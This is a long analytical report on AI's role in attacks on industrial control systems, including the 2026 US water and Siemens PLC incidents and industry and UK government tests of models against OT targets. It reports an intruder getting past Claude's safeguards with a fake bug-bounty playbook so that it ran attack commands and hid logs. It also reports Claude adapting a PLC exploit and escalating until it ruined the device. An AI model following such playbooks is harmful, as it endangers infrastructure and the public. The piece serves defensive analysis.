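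Dragos also has a commercial interest in how people interpret the case. It argues that defences based only on prevention will become less effective, and that plants need to monitor their control networks for intruders. It sells a platform for doing this and advertises it on the download page for its full report. The recommendation may well be right, since a utility that reviews its alerts once a day could miss an intruder who moves from the office network to the boundary within hours. But Monterrey is an odd case to base it on, because the preventive control held there. The lesson that is easiest to apply is to put strong authentication on anything that connects the office to the plant, which Dragos also recommends.

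Dragos advertises the report as the "first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment", which a hurried reader could take to mean that the attacker got inside that environment. But in its analysis, Dragos says clearly that this didn't happen and complains about fear and hype in public discussion of AI attacks. Dragos sells OT security and has little to gain from playing down the threat, so those parts of its account deserve some extra trust.

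### How Anthropic and OpenAI responded

The intruder claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme in which organisations pay outsiders to find flaws in their systems. Claude at first objected to instructions to delete logs and hide the command history, pointing out that legitimate testers need to document their actions. The intruder then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which got past its safeguards. Gambit says Claude went on to execute thousands of commands on government networks, though Anthropic says Claude still refused some requests during the campaign.

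An Anthropic representative told Bloomberg in February that the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. Anthropic also said that it trains Claude on examples of such misuse, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, included probes that can disrupt misuse. The activity had gone on for at least a month, and Anthropic's statement suggests that it acted after an outside company had found the evidence. Anthropic's September report on misuse covers the same months but does not include the Mexican campaign among its case studies.

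OpenAI's position changed between February and May. In February, it said in The Star that it had identified the hacker's attempts to violate its usage policies, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. In May, it said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* that the campaign had used "non-OpenAI models", but that the intruder had also used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems. It called this kind of analysis dual use because legitimate security teams do it too.

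Both statements can be true if the models refused to help with hacking but agreed to summarise documents. Still, anyone who read only the first would have thought that OpenAI's models contributed nothing, whereas Dragos found that they processed the stolen data throughout. The point about dual use is reasonable. A request to summarise a large set of server records looks much the same whether or not the records belong to the person asking, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to people who investigate break-ins.

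Banning accounts has limits, because attackers can use stolen access keys or open-weight models, which leave no account to ban. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a different campaign for a month using only access keys stolen from its customers, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners.

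## AI-written scripts and the 2026 attacks on US industrial controllers

In late July 2026, attackers reached PLCs at water utilities in several US states, which the Monterrey intruder never managed to do, and some systems lost water pressure. Three weeks later, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens PLCs. The published evidence does not show that AI contributed to the pressure losses. Officials did not mention AI when they reported those losses, and the agencies' later warning did not report any physical consequences.

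### The August advisory on Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a joint advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. The agencies warn that unnamed attackers are using AI to write exploits for Siemens PLCs in the United States and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The attackers look for internet-exposed PLCs with outdated software, default passwords or other weaknesses.

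The agencies say the main targets are manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. They add that defence manufacturers use the same PLCs and could become targets too. The equipment they list includes Siemens' safety controllers, but they don't claim that anyone has tampered with a safety system.

Most of the activity the agencies describe is preparation. The attackers are learning what equipment a site has and how it works (reconnaissance), and testing and refining their scripts against particular models of PLC (capability development). They have read data from PLCs and written data to them. Writing is much more serious than reading, because a changed value can alter what a pump does. The agencies are unsure why the attackers wrote data, but suggest it may have been for reconnaissance, testing or positioning for a later attack.

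The agencies say this testing takes place on PLCs that American companies are using, not on separate test equipment as in Assante and Lee's account. Even an attacker who only wanted to try out a script could therefore stop a real process.

The agencies list disrupted production, safety incidents and damaged equipment as possible consequences, but report no cases of any of them. They also don't say how many PLCs were affected or name any victims.

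### The evidence that AI wrote the scripts

The agencies publish no evidence that AI wrote the scripts. They don't reproduce any of the code, name a model or explain how they identified the scripts as AI-written. At Monterrey, by contrast, investigators had the intruder's conversations with Claude.

The agencies may have similar evidence and be keeping it secret, as intelligence agencies often do. Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* that several agencies referred questions to the NSA and the White House, and that neither had replied by publication.

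The claim that the attackers used a language model to write scripts is plausible, because many programmers now use one for short scripts and attackers probably do too. But because the practice is common, it shows little about how much the model helped. The attackers might be beginners who could not have written the scripts themselves, or experienced programmers who used the model to save a few hours.

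The agencies tell operators to look for signs such as connections at odd hours or from unexpected countries, and changes to a PLC without a work order. These signs don't help determine whether AI wrote the script, because an operator would see the same ones if a person had written it.

### The attacks on water utilities

The water attacks began in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July and disrupted utilities in more than 30 communities, according to *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*, a regularly updated account by the security company Tenable. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the attack disabled the computerised controls and shut down the well and the treatment plant for about two hours. In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, staff disconnected equipment at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations to stop the attack, and crews ran the system by hand. State officials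 said the attacks did not affect drinking water quality.

The most serious publicly confirmed effect was a drop in water pressure at the Clayton County Water Authority, near Atlanta, Georgia. The authority advised its 300,000 customers to boil their water and restored service within hours.

The main official account is *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), which the FBI and EPA issued on 30 July. The attackers reached two models of Rockwell PLC over the internet and changed the devices' passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor the equipment or, in some cases, control it. At least one organisation also found altered PLC programs at several sites.

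Utilities told the FBI about lost pressure and flooding. Lost pressure is a health risk because it can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. The severity of the effects depended on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could take over by hand. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which may have let the attackers repeat a successful attack at many sites.

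Estimates of the scale changed over the next few weeks. ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) added five states to the official count of seven, citing unnamed sources. The security company Forescout attributes the figure of 12 to the FBI and EPA, but their notice gives seven. CISA then published a national figure in guidance that Paganini's *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026) dates to 21 August. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes that figure.

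| Date in 2026 | Source | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Minnesota's state IT agency | More than 30 water systems in Minnesota |
| 30 July | FBI and EPA | Utilities in at least 7 states |
| 1 August | Michigan's environment department | 9 municipal water systems in Michigan |
| 4 August | ABC News | At least 12 states |
| 21 August | CISA | More than 100 internet-exposed systems targeted in July |

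CISA's July figure of over 100 counts systems that attackers targeted, which does not necessarily mean they got in. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) calls these systems utilities in its headline, but one utility can own many exposed systems. Forescout counted 16 sites with affected equipment in Plymouth alone. Whether it refers to systems or utilities, the figure is small compared with the country's 152,000 public water systems, a total from CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*.

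SecureWorld also reports CISA's view that none of the attacks caused significant disruption, and describes them as mostly attempts at reconnaissance and access. That description is hard to reconcile with flooding and a boil-water notice for 300,000 customers. On 30 July, CISA itself had reported boil-water notices and sustained manual operation. CISA's view may be fair if "significant" means long or widespread, because the outages with a published duration lasted only hours.

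The FBI and EPA do not mention AI in their notice, and no US agency appears to have publicly given AI a role in the water attacks. But at least one news report connects the two warnings. Greig writes that the August advisory appears to expand the campaign beyond water. The five agencies say only that attackers are targeting more than Siemens PLCs. They do not mention the July incidents, in which the FBI had seen only Rockwell equipment affected.

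### How many controllers are exposed

On 3 August, Forescout counted 4,407 Rockwell controllers exposed to the internet, 2,844 of them in the United States. More than 70% of those in the US were on mobile phone networks, which utilities often use to reach remote pumps and tanks. In the cities under attack, Forescout found 22 exposed controllers, 19 of them on the same mobile carrier's network. It could not confirm that attackers had compromised any of the 22.

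The Hacker News' *Over 4,400 Rockwell PLCs Exposed Online, 22 Found in Water Attack Cities* (2026) cautions that these figures count controllers, not water utilities or victims. Many of the controllers may run factories or other equipment, and Forescout searched for only one manufacturer's controllers. Tenable cites higher figures from April, 5,219 worldwide and 3,891 in the United States, but they came from another data source, so the difference doesn't show that owners disconnected 800 controllers in four months.

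Forescout's own series is better for judging the trend. It fell 47%, from 7,814 in March 2020 to 4,169 in June 2026, then rose slightly by August. Rockwell told customers in 2018, 2024 and March 2026 not to connect controllers directly to the internet, and the advice seems to work, but very slowly.

### The Iranian-affiliated campaign

*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory of 7 April from the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF), attributes an earlier campaign to a group affiliated with Iran. Since at least March, the group had disrupted PLCs in local government, water and energy by tampering with project files (which hold a PLC's program and settings) and with the data on operators' screens. Some victims lost money. The agencies think the campaign escalated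 in response to the fighting between Iran, the United States and Israel.

In an update on 22 July, the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury reported that the group had loaded a program onto one victim's PLC. The program kept the PLC's normal functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning to the operators. They don't report that an accident followed.

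Neither version mentions AI. According to Tenable, OpenAI disclosed in October 2024 that CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had used ChatGPT to help research targets and debug code. That makes it plausible that Iranian groups still use language models, but it isn't evidence that they used one in any particular attack in 2026. The agencies say they have reported similar activity by CyberAv3ngers before, but they don't attribute the new campaign to the group.

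The attacks in Minnesota began four days after the update. The timing is suggestive, and CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* reports that officials suspect a link with Iran-backed hackers. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), a think-tank analysis, calls the attacks Iranian without qualification. But the National Rural Water Association and CISA's *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems* describes attribution as pending a federal investigation, and *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems* (Jones, 2026) still described Iranian involvement as suspected on 20 August. Forescout found similar methods and equipment in the two campaigns but no confirmed link.

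| Activity | Equipment | Official attribution | Reported effects | Role of AI in official accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign since March 2026 | Rockwell, Schneider and Siemens | Iranian-affiliated group | Disruption, financial loss, disabled alarm and shutdown logic | None mentioned |
| Water attacks from late July | Rockwell | None | Lost pressure, flooding, boil-water notices | None mentioned |
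| Activity in the August advisory | Siemens | None | None | AI-written scripts |

The same people could be behind the activity in all three rows, since Siemens PLCs appear in the first and the last, but nobody has published evidence of this. The Iranian attribution, the flooding and the AI scripts each come from a different row, so an argument that combines them depends on that unproven link.

The empty entries for AI don't prove that the attackers worked without it. An investigator examining a PLC may be able to see that a computer connected and changed a password, but not whether a model wrote the script. The FBI and EPA were also writing an urgent notice to get operators to disconnect equipment, and that advice is the same whether or not AI wrote the script. The number of communities hit within two days suggests automation, but a person can write a short script that repeats the same action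 without using AI.

### More attacks or worse ones

The water attacks are useful evidence about uplift even if AI played no part in them, because they show how little an attacker needs. An attacker who finds an exposed PLC doesn't have to get through the office network or cross the IT/OT boundary, and can lock operators out without understanding the process. Forescout says the attackers could have caused all the publicly described effects without exploiting a software flaw. A model that wrote better exploits or explained the plant's drawings would have added very little to an attack like this.

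AI could still increase the number of attacks. In July, attackers targeted more than 100 water systems, while at least 2,844 controllers of one make alone were exposed in the United States. Systems and controllers aren't directly comparable, but these figures suggest that the attackers didn't run out of targets. More attackers, or the same ones working faster, could probably have done more damage. Models might help beginners start and save experienced attackers time.

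Beginners can also learn by copying experienced groups, though. Tenable reports that more than 60 hacktivist groups have adopted CyberAv3ngers' methods since the war began. For a newcomer who can do this, the uplift from a model is only what it adds to the copied method. Even the scripts in the August advisory rely on freely available industrial software, which a human programmer could use too.

A larger number of attacks can also make the worst one worse. Tenable warns that newcomers may not understand or control the effects of tampering with a PLC. Suppose one attack in 500 happens to hit a plant where a lockout is really dangerous. With 100 attacks a year, this would happen about once every five years, and with 1,000 it would happen twice a year, even if no attacker became any more skilled. (These numbers are invented.)

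The program that disabled alarms and shutdown logic is the main reason to think that AI could also directly increase the severity of attacks. The attackers had to work out which instructions protected the process and leave the rest running. That takes some understanding of the program, and language models are good at explaining other people's code. A model might therefore greatly help an attacker who had stolen a project file but couldn't read it. The size of this benefit is uncertain because plants use a lot of ladder logic and researchers have mostly tested models on structured text. The Iranian-affiliated group may also have done this work without AI.

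The five agencies emphasise that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working scripts and tools for attacking control systems, and that it helps attackers adapt to defences. Brian Proctor, who runs the OT security testing company Frenos, told Greig that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". He also called the activity in the advisory the first half of an attack, and said that the second half takes little effort once the first is done.

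The agencies' claim about expertise and time is credible for the scripts, but they give no measurement to support "dramatically", and an attack involves more than writing a script. Proctor's remark about the second half holds for a crude disruption but is less convincing for planned damage, since the attackers behind Ukraine's 2016 blackout had got into the control network and still failed in the last phase of their attack.

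Attackers need the least expertise for PLCs that anyone can reach and reconfigure, and more for those with a password, a firewall or an unfamiliar program. The July attacks were on exposed equipment, so they can't show how much AI would help against better-protected plants. Measuring that requires controlled tests, and companies including Forescout have begun to run such tests in laboratories.

If the agencies are right, the number of groups attacking PLCs should grow, and each should move more quickly from one make of equipment to another. Investigators could check this by comparing how long groups took to produce working scripts before and after they began using models. No agency has published such figures.

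### Why the advice is familiar

The August advisory contains almost no defences specific to AI. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA tell operators to list their Siemens PLCs, install security updates, take the PLCs off the internet, tighten access, monitor connections, turn off features they don't need and ask Siemens for advice on particular models. The FBI and EPA gave much the same advice about Rockwell equipment in July.

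This is reasonable, because a script written by AI, like one written by a person, has to reach the PLC and send commands that the PLC accepts. Removing the connection stops both kinds of script, as does the physical switch on some controllers that blocks remote changes to the program, since a remote attacker can't turn it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), Benny Czarny, chief executive of the security company OPSWAT, says that AI makes the problem more urgent, but that the real lesson is to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems. Dana Simberkoff of the software company AvePoint similarly told SecureWorld that "AI increases the urgency, but the vulnerabilities were already there."

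AI may still change which familiar measure deserves priority. A plant that installs updates only during planned stops will fall further behind if attackers can produce a working script soon after a flaw becomes public. In 2022, Rockwell discontinued one of the two PLC models targeted in the July attacks, so Forescout expects no more updates for it. Disconnecting a PLC protects it from remote scripts, even for flaws that nobody has found yet, so it is a better first step than patching for a utility that can't do everything at once.

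The ability to run equipment by hand also matters more if attacks become more frequent. In Plymouth, crews ran the system manually while colleagues reconfigured the equipment. The FBI and EPA recommend practising manual operation, and the April advisory recommends keeping tested copies of PLC programs offline. An attacker may have altered the program before the last backup, so the FBI and EPA also advise checking a copy for malicious changes before restoring it.

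In April, EPA told water systems that security improvements often involve changes to procedures rather than costly new equipment, so utilities with few technical resources can still make them. A harder problem is that a utility may not know it is exposed. A contractor may have installed a mobile modem years ago to avoid drives to a remote pump, and CISA warns that even utilities with mature security should check for such connections. The July update on the Iranian-affiliated campaign advises owners to discuss the threat with their service providers, some of whom may not know about it.

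## Two industry tests of models against industrial targets

Two security companies have begun to test how much AI helps people attack industrial equipment. In September 2026, Forescout described how a researcher and Claude had adapted a known exploit to a different PLC. They attacked a real device but attempted only one task. In October, Frenos reported how well ten models could plan attacks on industrial systems. It had thousands of results, but none of the attacks were carried out.

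### One exploit, two controllers

An exploit for one model of PLC often fails on a similar model because it depends on details of the first model's internal software. Adapting the exploit means working out the matching details for each new model. Few people have the skills to do this, which gives some protection to owners of old equipment with known flaws. Forescout wanted to know whether AI could adapt exploits.

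Forescout's researchers had written an exploit for one PLC. They began with that exploit, a similar PLC and a copy of the similar PLC's firmware. Claude ran as an agent with tools for analysing code and a connection to the second PLC. It could write an exploit, try it, see what happened and ask the researcher for help.

The task was harder than most tests of AI on ordinary software. Models in Forescout's earlier work could read the source code, but here Claude had only the machine code and no debugger to show what was happening inside the PLC when an attempt failed.

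Claude first had to confirm that the PLC had the flaw. In one session, it pointed to what may be a different, previously unknown flaw, which Forescout set aside. In another, it misread the code and produced an exploit that didn't work, but its notes helped in the next session. Claude then crashed the PLC with some steering from the researcher. Forescout says this was not the difficult part, although a crash might be all that an unsophisticated attacker who reached a pump station wants.

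Claude stalled on the difficult part, which was making the PLC run code of the attacker's choosing. It tested wrong explanations, analysed unrelated code and several times filled its context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. The researcher switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, with a larger context window, told it to ask for help when unsure, and showed it where in the code the flaw lay. After more joint work, Claude worked out why its code never ran on this PLC and adapted the exploit. Once it had a first working version, it produced two harmless demonstrations in only 12 minutes.

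In a new session, the researcher asked Claude to extend the exploit into a tool for controlling the PLC remotely. Claude tried more and more complex versions until one of them permanently ruined the device.

Forescout takes the 12 minutes as a sign that attackers could increasingly automate what they do after breaking in. The ruined PLC makes this less convincing. Claude produced the simple demonstrations quickly, but the program a serious attacker would want never worked. Forescout also doesn't describe any machinery connected to the PLC, so the experiment stopped well short of producing a planned physical effect.

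### What the researcher supplied

Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's head of research, told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude "needed the researcher's help to focus on what to exploit and how". The researcher also recognised dead ends, corrected false leads and supplied extra context about the code. Forescout's team had already written the original exploit.

Forescout accepts that the same researcher could arguably have adapted the exploit alone, in less time, at lower cost and without losing the PLC. For this expert, the uplift may have been zero or even negative. A beginner might have had much more to gain, but could not have given Claude the help it needed. The people most likely to benefit from a model like this may be between the two, such as someone skilled at attacking ordinary software who has never worked on a PLC, but Forescout didn't test anyone like that.

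Forescout spent $535.74 on Claude during the last stage of developing the exploit, in a session that totalled 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days. These figures leave out the earlier sessions, the researcher's pay and the price of a new PLC, but ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* presents them as the figures for the whole exploit.

Even a full account of the costs wouldn't show whether the method is cheap, because most of the effort went into one problem specific to this PLC. If another PLC model has a similar problem, Claude might solve it in an hour using the notes from this one. If it has a different problem, the attacker might have to spend as much again. Forescout worries that AI could lower the cost of attacking each additional target, but an experiment with one target can't show whether it does.

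It is also unclear whether an ordinary customer could have done the same. Anthropic blocks some exploit work by default in its Opus and Sonnet models, but has a programme that adjusts these safeguards for verified defenders. Forescout has joined the programme, but didn't say in its account of the experiment whether the researcher used this access. If the researcher did, an attacker with an ordinary account might have met more refusals.

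But that barrier is unlikely to last. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that one open-weight model performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of individual cyber skills. The open-weight model was four to seven months behind the leading models on those tests and on longer simulated attacks. An attacker who runs such a model on their own computers doesn't need Anthropic's permission. The model Forescout used is no longer far ahead of what anyone can download, though AISI's result doesn't show that the open-weight model could adapt a PLC exploit.

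### The hurdles that remain

Forescout concludes that such attacks will probably be less attractive than the alternatives for now, because they are difficult and expensive and require expertise. An attacker can often change what a PLC does through its ordinary engineering functions, without exploiting a flaw, and thousands of controllers are already reachable from the internet.

An attacker would take the trouble mainly because running their own code on a PLC can give them finer control, including over safety functions. In earlier research, Forescout showed how an attacker could use the original exploit to defeat a movable bridge's safety system. That took so much expertise and effort that Forescout told readers defending against such attacks should probably not be among their top priorities. It now thinks owners should reconsider, because a flaw that is hard to exploit today may become easier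 to exploit.

Forescout's case for a rapid trend comes mostly from other software. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* reports that 93% of 50 models failed to develop an exploit in Forescout's 2025 tests. In 2026, half of the new models produced a simple one without human help. This is fast progress, and developers have also released stronger models than the two Forescout used on the PLC. But much of the PLC's difficulty came from the lack of source code and a debugger, so progress there could be slower.

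Forescout recommends ranking flaws by whether an attacker can reach the device, how exploitable the flaw is and what the device does in the industrial process. That seems right even if progress is slow. A flaw in an exposed PLC that controls a town's water pressure is urgent even if it is hard to exploit, while the same flaw in an isolated PLC that runs a car park barrier can wait.

### Ten models on paper

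The Frenos test covers a different skill, attack planning. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to put together the steps needed to reach a specific objective. Of the nearly 17,000 tests Frenos ran, 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan.

| Models | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
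|---|---|
| Three models with the best scores | Roughly 90% |
| Three models that Frenos classed as frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

These percentages depend on how Frenos decided that a plan was successful, which Sabin doesn't explain. Suppose a plan has five steps and a model gets each one right 75% of the time. If the marker accepts only plans with no mistakes, the model will succeed 24% of the time. If the marker allows one wrong step, it will succeed 63% of the time. The results also depend on who marks the plans. A control engineer might reject a plan that another language model would pass, because the engineer knows that a pump in the plan can't run backwards.

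Sabin's article doesn't say how Frenos defined "frontier", or whether the term also applied to the three models that scored 90%. The word usually refers to the most capable models, and the article opens by saying that the most advanced models can plan such attacks with alarming success. Yet the three models that Frenos classed as frontier did worse than an open-weight model.

Refusals could explain some of the difference, though Sabin doesn't say how Frenos treated them. Leading companies train their models to turn down requests like these, and a test might count a refusal as a failed plan. A model that refused 70% of the requests and planned perfectly the rest of the time would score 30% because of its safeguards, not because it couldn't plan an attack. An attacker who got around those safeguards, as the Monterrey intruder did with a detailed playbook, could do much better than the score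 suggests.

Chance may explain some of the smaller gaps. If Frenos divided the 2,520 attempts equally, each model had 252. With that many attempts, a model with a true success rate of about 30% can score six points higher or lower by chance. The open-weight model's lead of about four points over the best of the three frontier models may therefore not reflect a real difference. The gap between these models and the ones at 90% is far too large for chance to explain.

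If the scoring was reasonable, the 90% result should probably worry infrastructure owners most. Planning an attack on an industrial system used to require someone who could read a plant's documents and see how its parts fitted together. Three models can apparently do a version of this reliably when given the right information. The open-weight scores are more reassuring, but perhaps not for long. If open-weight models are only four to seven months behind in this skill too, an attacker could have a free model at the 90% level during 2027.

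Frenos did not name any of the models. It may have wanted to avoid telling attackers which ones to use, which would be reasonable. But without the names, nobody else can repeat the test on the same models, check whether a newer version does better, or find out whether the high scorers are available to the public. Utilities also can't use the results to choose a model for their own defence. Frenos could give the names to the developers and a government institute without publishing them.

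Both companies gain from public concern about attacks on OT. Frenos has a particularly direct interest because it sells an AI platform that simulates such attacks, as CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog* describes. A study showing that AI plans these attacks well makes the product look good. Forescout also sells OT security, but it reported the ruined PLC and the point about the researcher working alone, neither of which helps its sales.

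### From a plan to an attack

A plan that fits the description of a system can still fail on the system itself. Suppose a model is given a description of the town's water system and proposes using the contractor's remote access to reach the engineering workstation, then changing the limits on a pump. A marker with the same description might accept every step. But the contractor may have changed the password, the workstation may be switched off at night, or the PLC may have a physical switch that blocks remote changes. An operator may also notice the falling water level and run the pump by hand.

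Suppose, for illustration, that the model produces a valid plan 90% of the time, and that these obstacles leave each of the plan's five steps with an 80% chance of working. Frenos would record 90%, but the chance of completing the attack would be 0.9 × 0.8⁵, or about 29%.

An agent that can see what went wrong and try again will do better. If it gets a second try at each step, with the same odds of success, each step works 96% of the time and the chance of completing the attack rises to about 73%. An agent might also recover from a bad first plan by learning about the plant as it goes. It could therefore do better in practice than its planning score suggests.

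Retrying is risky for an attacker, because a failed login may alert somebody and a failed attempt on a PLC may crash it. In Forescout's laboratory, Claude could keep trying for days because nobody was defending the PLC, but it eventually destroyed the device. Forescout advises owners to watch for repeated crashes and odd network traffic, since AI-written exploits may be unstable enough to reveal an attacker.

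Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin was less reassuring. He told Sabin that AI agents can already explore networks and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alerts. He and Forescout are talking about different parts of an attack. Reading files on an office network looks like ordinary work, while a PLC restarting six times in an afternoon would stand out.

The Monterrey case is a small real example of the gap between planning and execution. Claude chose a sensible target and a plausible way in, and a grader who judged only the plan might well have passed it. Claude then failed to guess the password. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) credits decent password hygiene for that failure.

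Frenos also supplied the information about the targets, which a real attacker would have to find or steal. Harry Thomas, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Sabin that AI could also help gather it by patiently mapping a control network once an attacker was inside. That may be true, but the test isn't evidence for it, because the plan was built on information Frenos had supplied.

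Other tests show that models can carry out attacks as well as plan them. The *PLCBench* agents caused harm in nearly a third of their runs, although only to simulated processes. The consultancy Booz Allen tested models on physical equipment. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that leading models achieved all eight goals in its laboratory and moved a robot arm within minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) adds that the models adapted when something blocked them, and took just over 16 minutes to get from a foothold at the network's edge to the control network.

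This result is much stronger evidence than a written plan, and makes it hard to argue that models can only describe an attack. But eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory are a small sample, so the success rate against real plants is still unknown. Moving a robot arm is also easier than using it to cause a particular kind of damage.

### Whether a better setup would raise the scores

Thomas told Sabin that Frenos had used a relatively simple harness, the software that gives a model tools, context and feedback. He thinks a more capable harness could have given the models "more of an edge". If so, the published scores understate what a well-equipped attacker could get from the same models.

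There is good evidence from ordinary networks that a model's performance depends on its harness (the software that runs it and gives it tools) and its computing budget. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the differences between models in that study disappeared once they had a better harness. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time the computing budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off.

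Forescout's experiment also fits this pattern, since Claude succeeded only after the researcher had improved its setup. But the researcher changed the model, the context window, the instructions and the information at about the same time, so it isn't clear which change mattered. Software could easily supply a larger context window or fetch the relevant code. Replacing the researcher's judgement about which ideas were dead ends would be harder, unless a stronger model had that judgement.

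A harness doesn't remove every difficulty. Booz Allen also gave nine leading models a real, unfamiliar flaw in a large piece of production software, and The Next Web reports that all nine scored zero, though nearly every model could exploit a flaw that the testers had planted. But Booz Allen also says that Anthropic's models spotted the real flaw and that one of them, Mythos, understood it well enough to exploit it, so the zeros probably reflect how the test was scored.

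In the Frenos test, a better harness would probably help the weaker models most, because the top three have little room to improve. If it raised the open-weight models' scores to nearly 90%, the study's most reassuring results would no longer hold, even with no new model released. Frenos could check this by rerunning the same tasks with a stronger harness. The new scores would still be for plans, and finding out how many of those plans work would require letting the models carry them out.

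## Cooling Tower, the UK government's simulated power plant

Cooling Tower, a simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), requires a model to carry out an attack on an industrial system from the first foothold to the end. In the Frenos test, models did not have to carry out their plans. No model finished Cooling Tower until May 2026, when a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts.

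### How the range works

Cooling Tower is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising and measuring attack or defence. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI gives few details of the simulated equipment when it announces results, which makes sense because a detailed description could end up in the training data of future models and spoil the test.

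AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes these ranges as networks of computers, services and flaws that experts arrange in a chain. The model starts as an attacker who has just got into the network, so it skips the first of the five stages of a physical attack, entering from outside. It still has to get through the IT part of the network before it reaches the control system. The *PLCBench* agents, by contrast, began with network access to the PLCs.

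AISI counts how many steps a model completes and how often it finishes the whole chain. The steps must be done in order, so a model that can't complete the third step scores two, even if it could have completed later ones. AISI also records how much text the model has used at each point, measured in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words, counting both text read and text written. The model spends many of these tokens rereading its own notes and earlier results.

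AISI's other long-running range, The Last Ones, is a useful comparison because it has no industrial part. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

### From no completions to three in ten

In April 2026, AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish The Last Ones but did not finish Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not finish Cooling Tower either, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

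AISI then received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this version had finished both ranges.

| Model | Cooling Tower | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | Not finished | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | Not finished | Finished in 2 of 10 attempts, later given as 3 of 10 |
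| Mythos Preview, May version | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts |

Both versions were called Mythos Preview. AISI points out that a later version of the same model can change an estimate of what the best models can do. A utility that tracked the risk by watching for new product names would have missed this change.

### Why the April failure said little about OT

Mythos got stuck in the IT part of Cooling Tower, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking operational technology. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 also failed on the earlier IT steps, not on the control system.

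A model's probability of finishing the range is its probability of getting through the IT part multiplied by its probability of completing the rest from there. If a model never gets through the IT part, its score gives no information about the second probability, and would be the same however much the model knew about control systems.

The April failure was still some evidence that this version of Mythos could not yet carry out a whole attack alone when it had to start in an office network and work towards the plant. But it did not show that internet-exposed PLCs, like those in the July water attacks, were safe, because an attacker can reach them without first getting through an IT network.

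The May result is more informative, because the model must have completed the industrial steps in the three successful attempts. It is harder to say how good the model was at them. AISI did not report where the other seven attempts ended, and the same score is compatible with very different levels of OT skill:

| Attempts that got through the IT part | Attempts that finished | Success rate on the industrial part |
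|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% |

The result also doesn't show that Mythos became better at OT between April and May. The early version might already have been able to complete the industrial steps, and the later one might just have been better at reaching them. The improvement on The Last Ones, an all-IT range, fits this explanation. A count of how many attempts reached the industrial part, and how many of those finished, would do much to settle the question.

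AISI also did not compare Mythos with people working without a model, so the May success doesn't measure uplift. What happens to the simulated plant depends on how its designers thought a plant would respond. Testing for physical harm requires a different set-up, such as a US Department of Energy testbed.

### How much ten attempts can show

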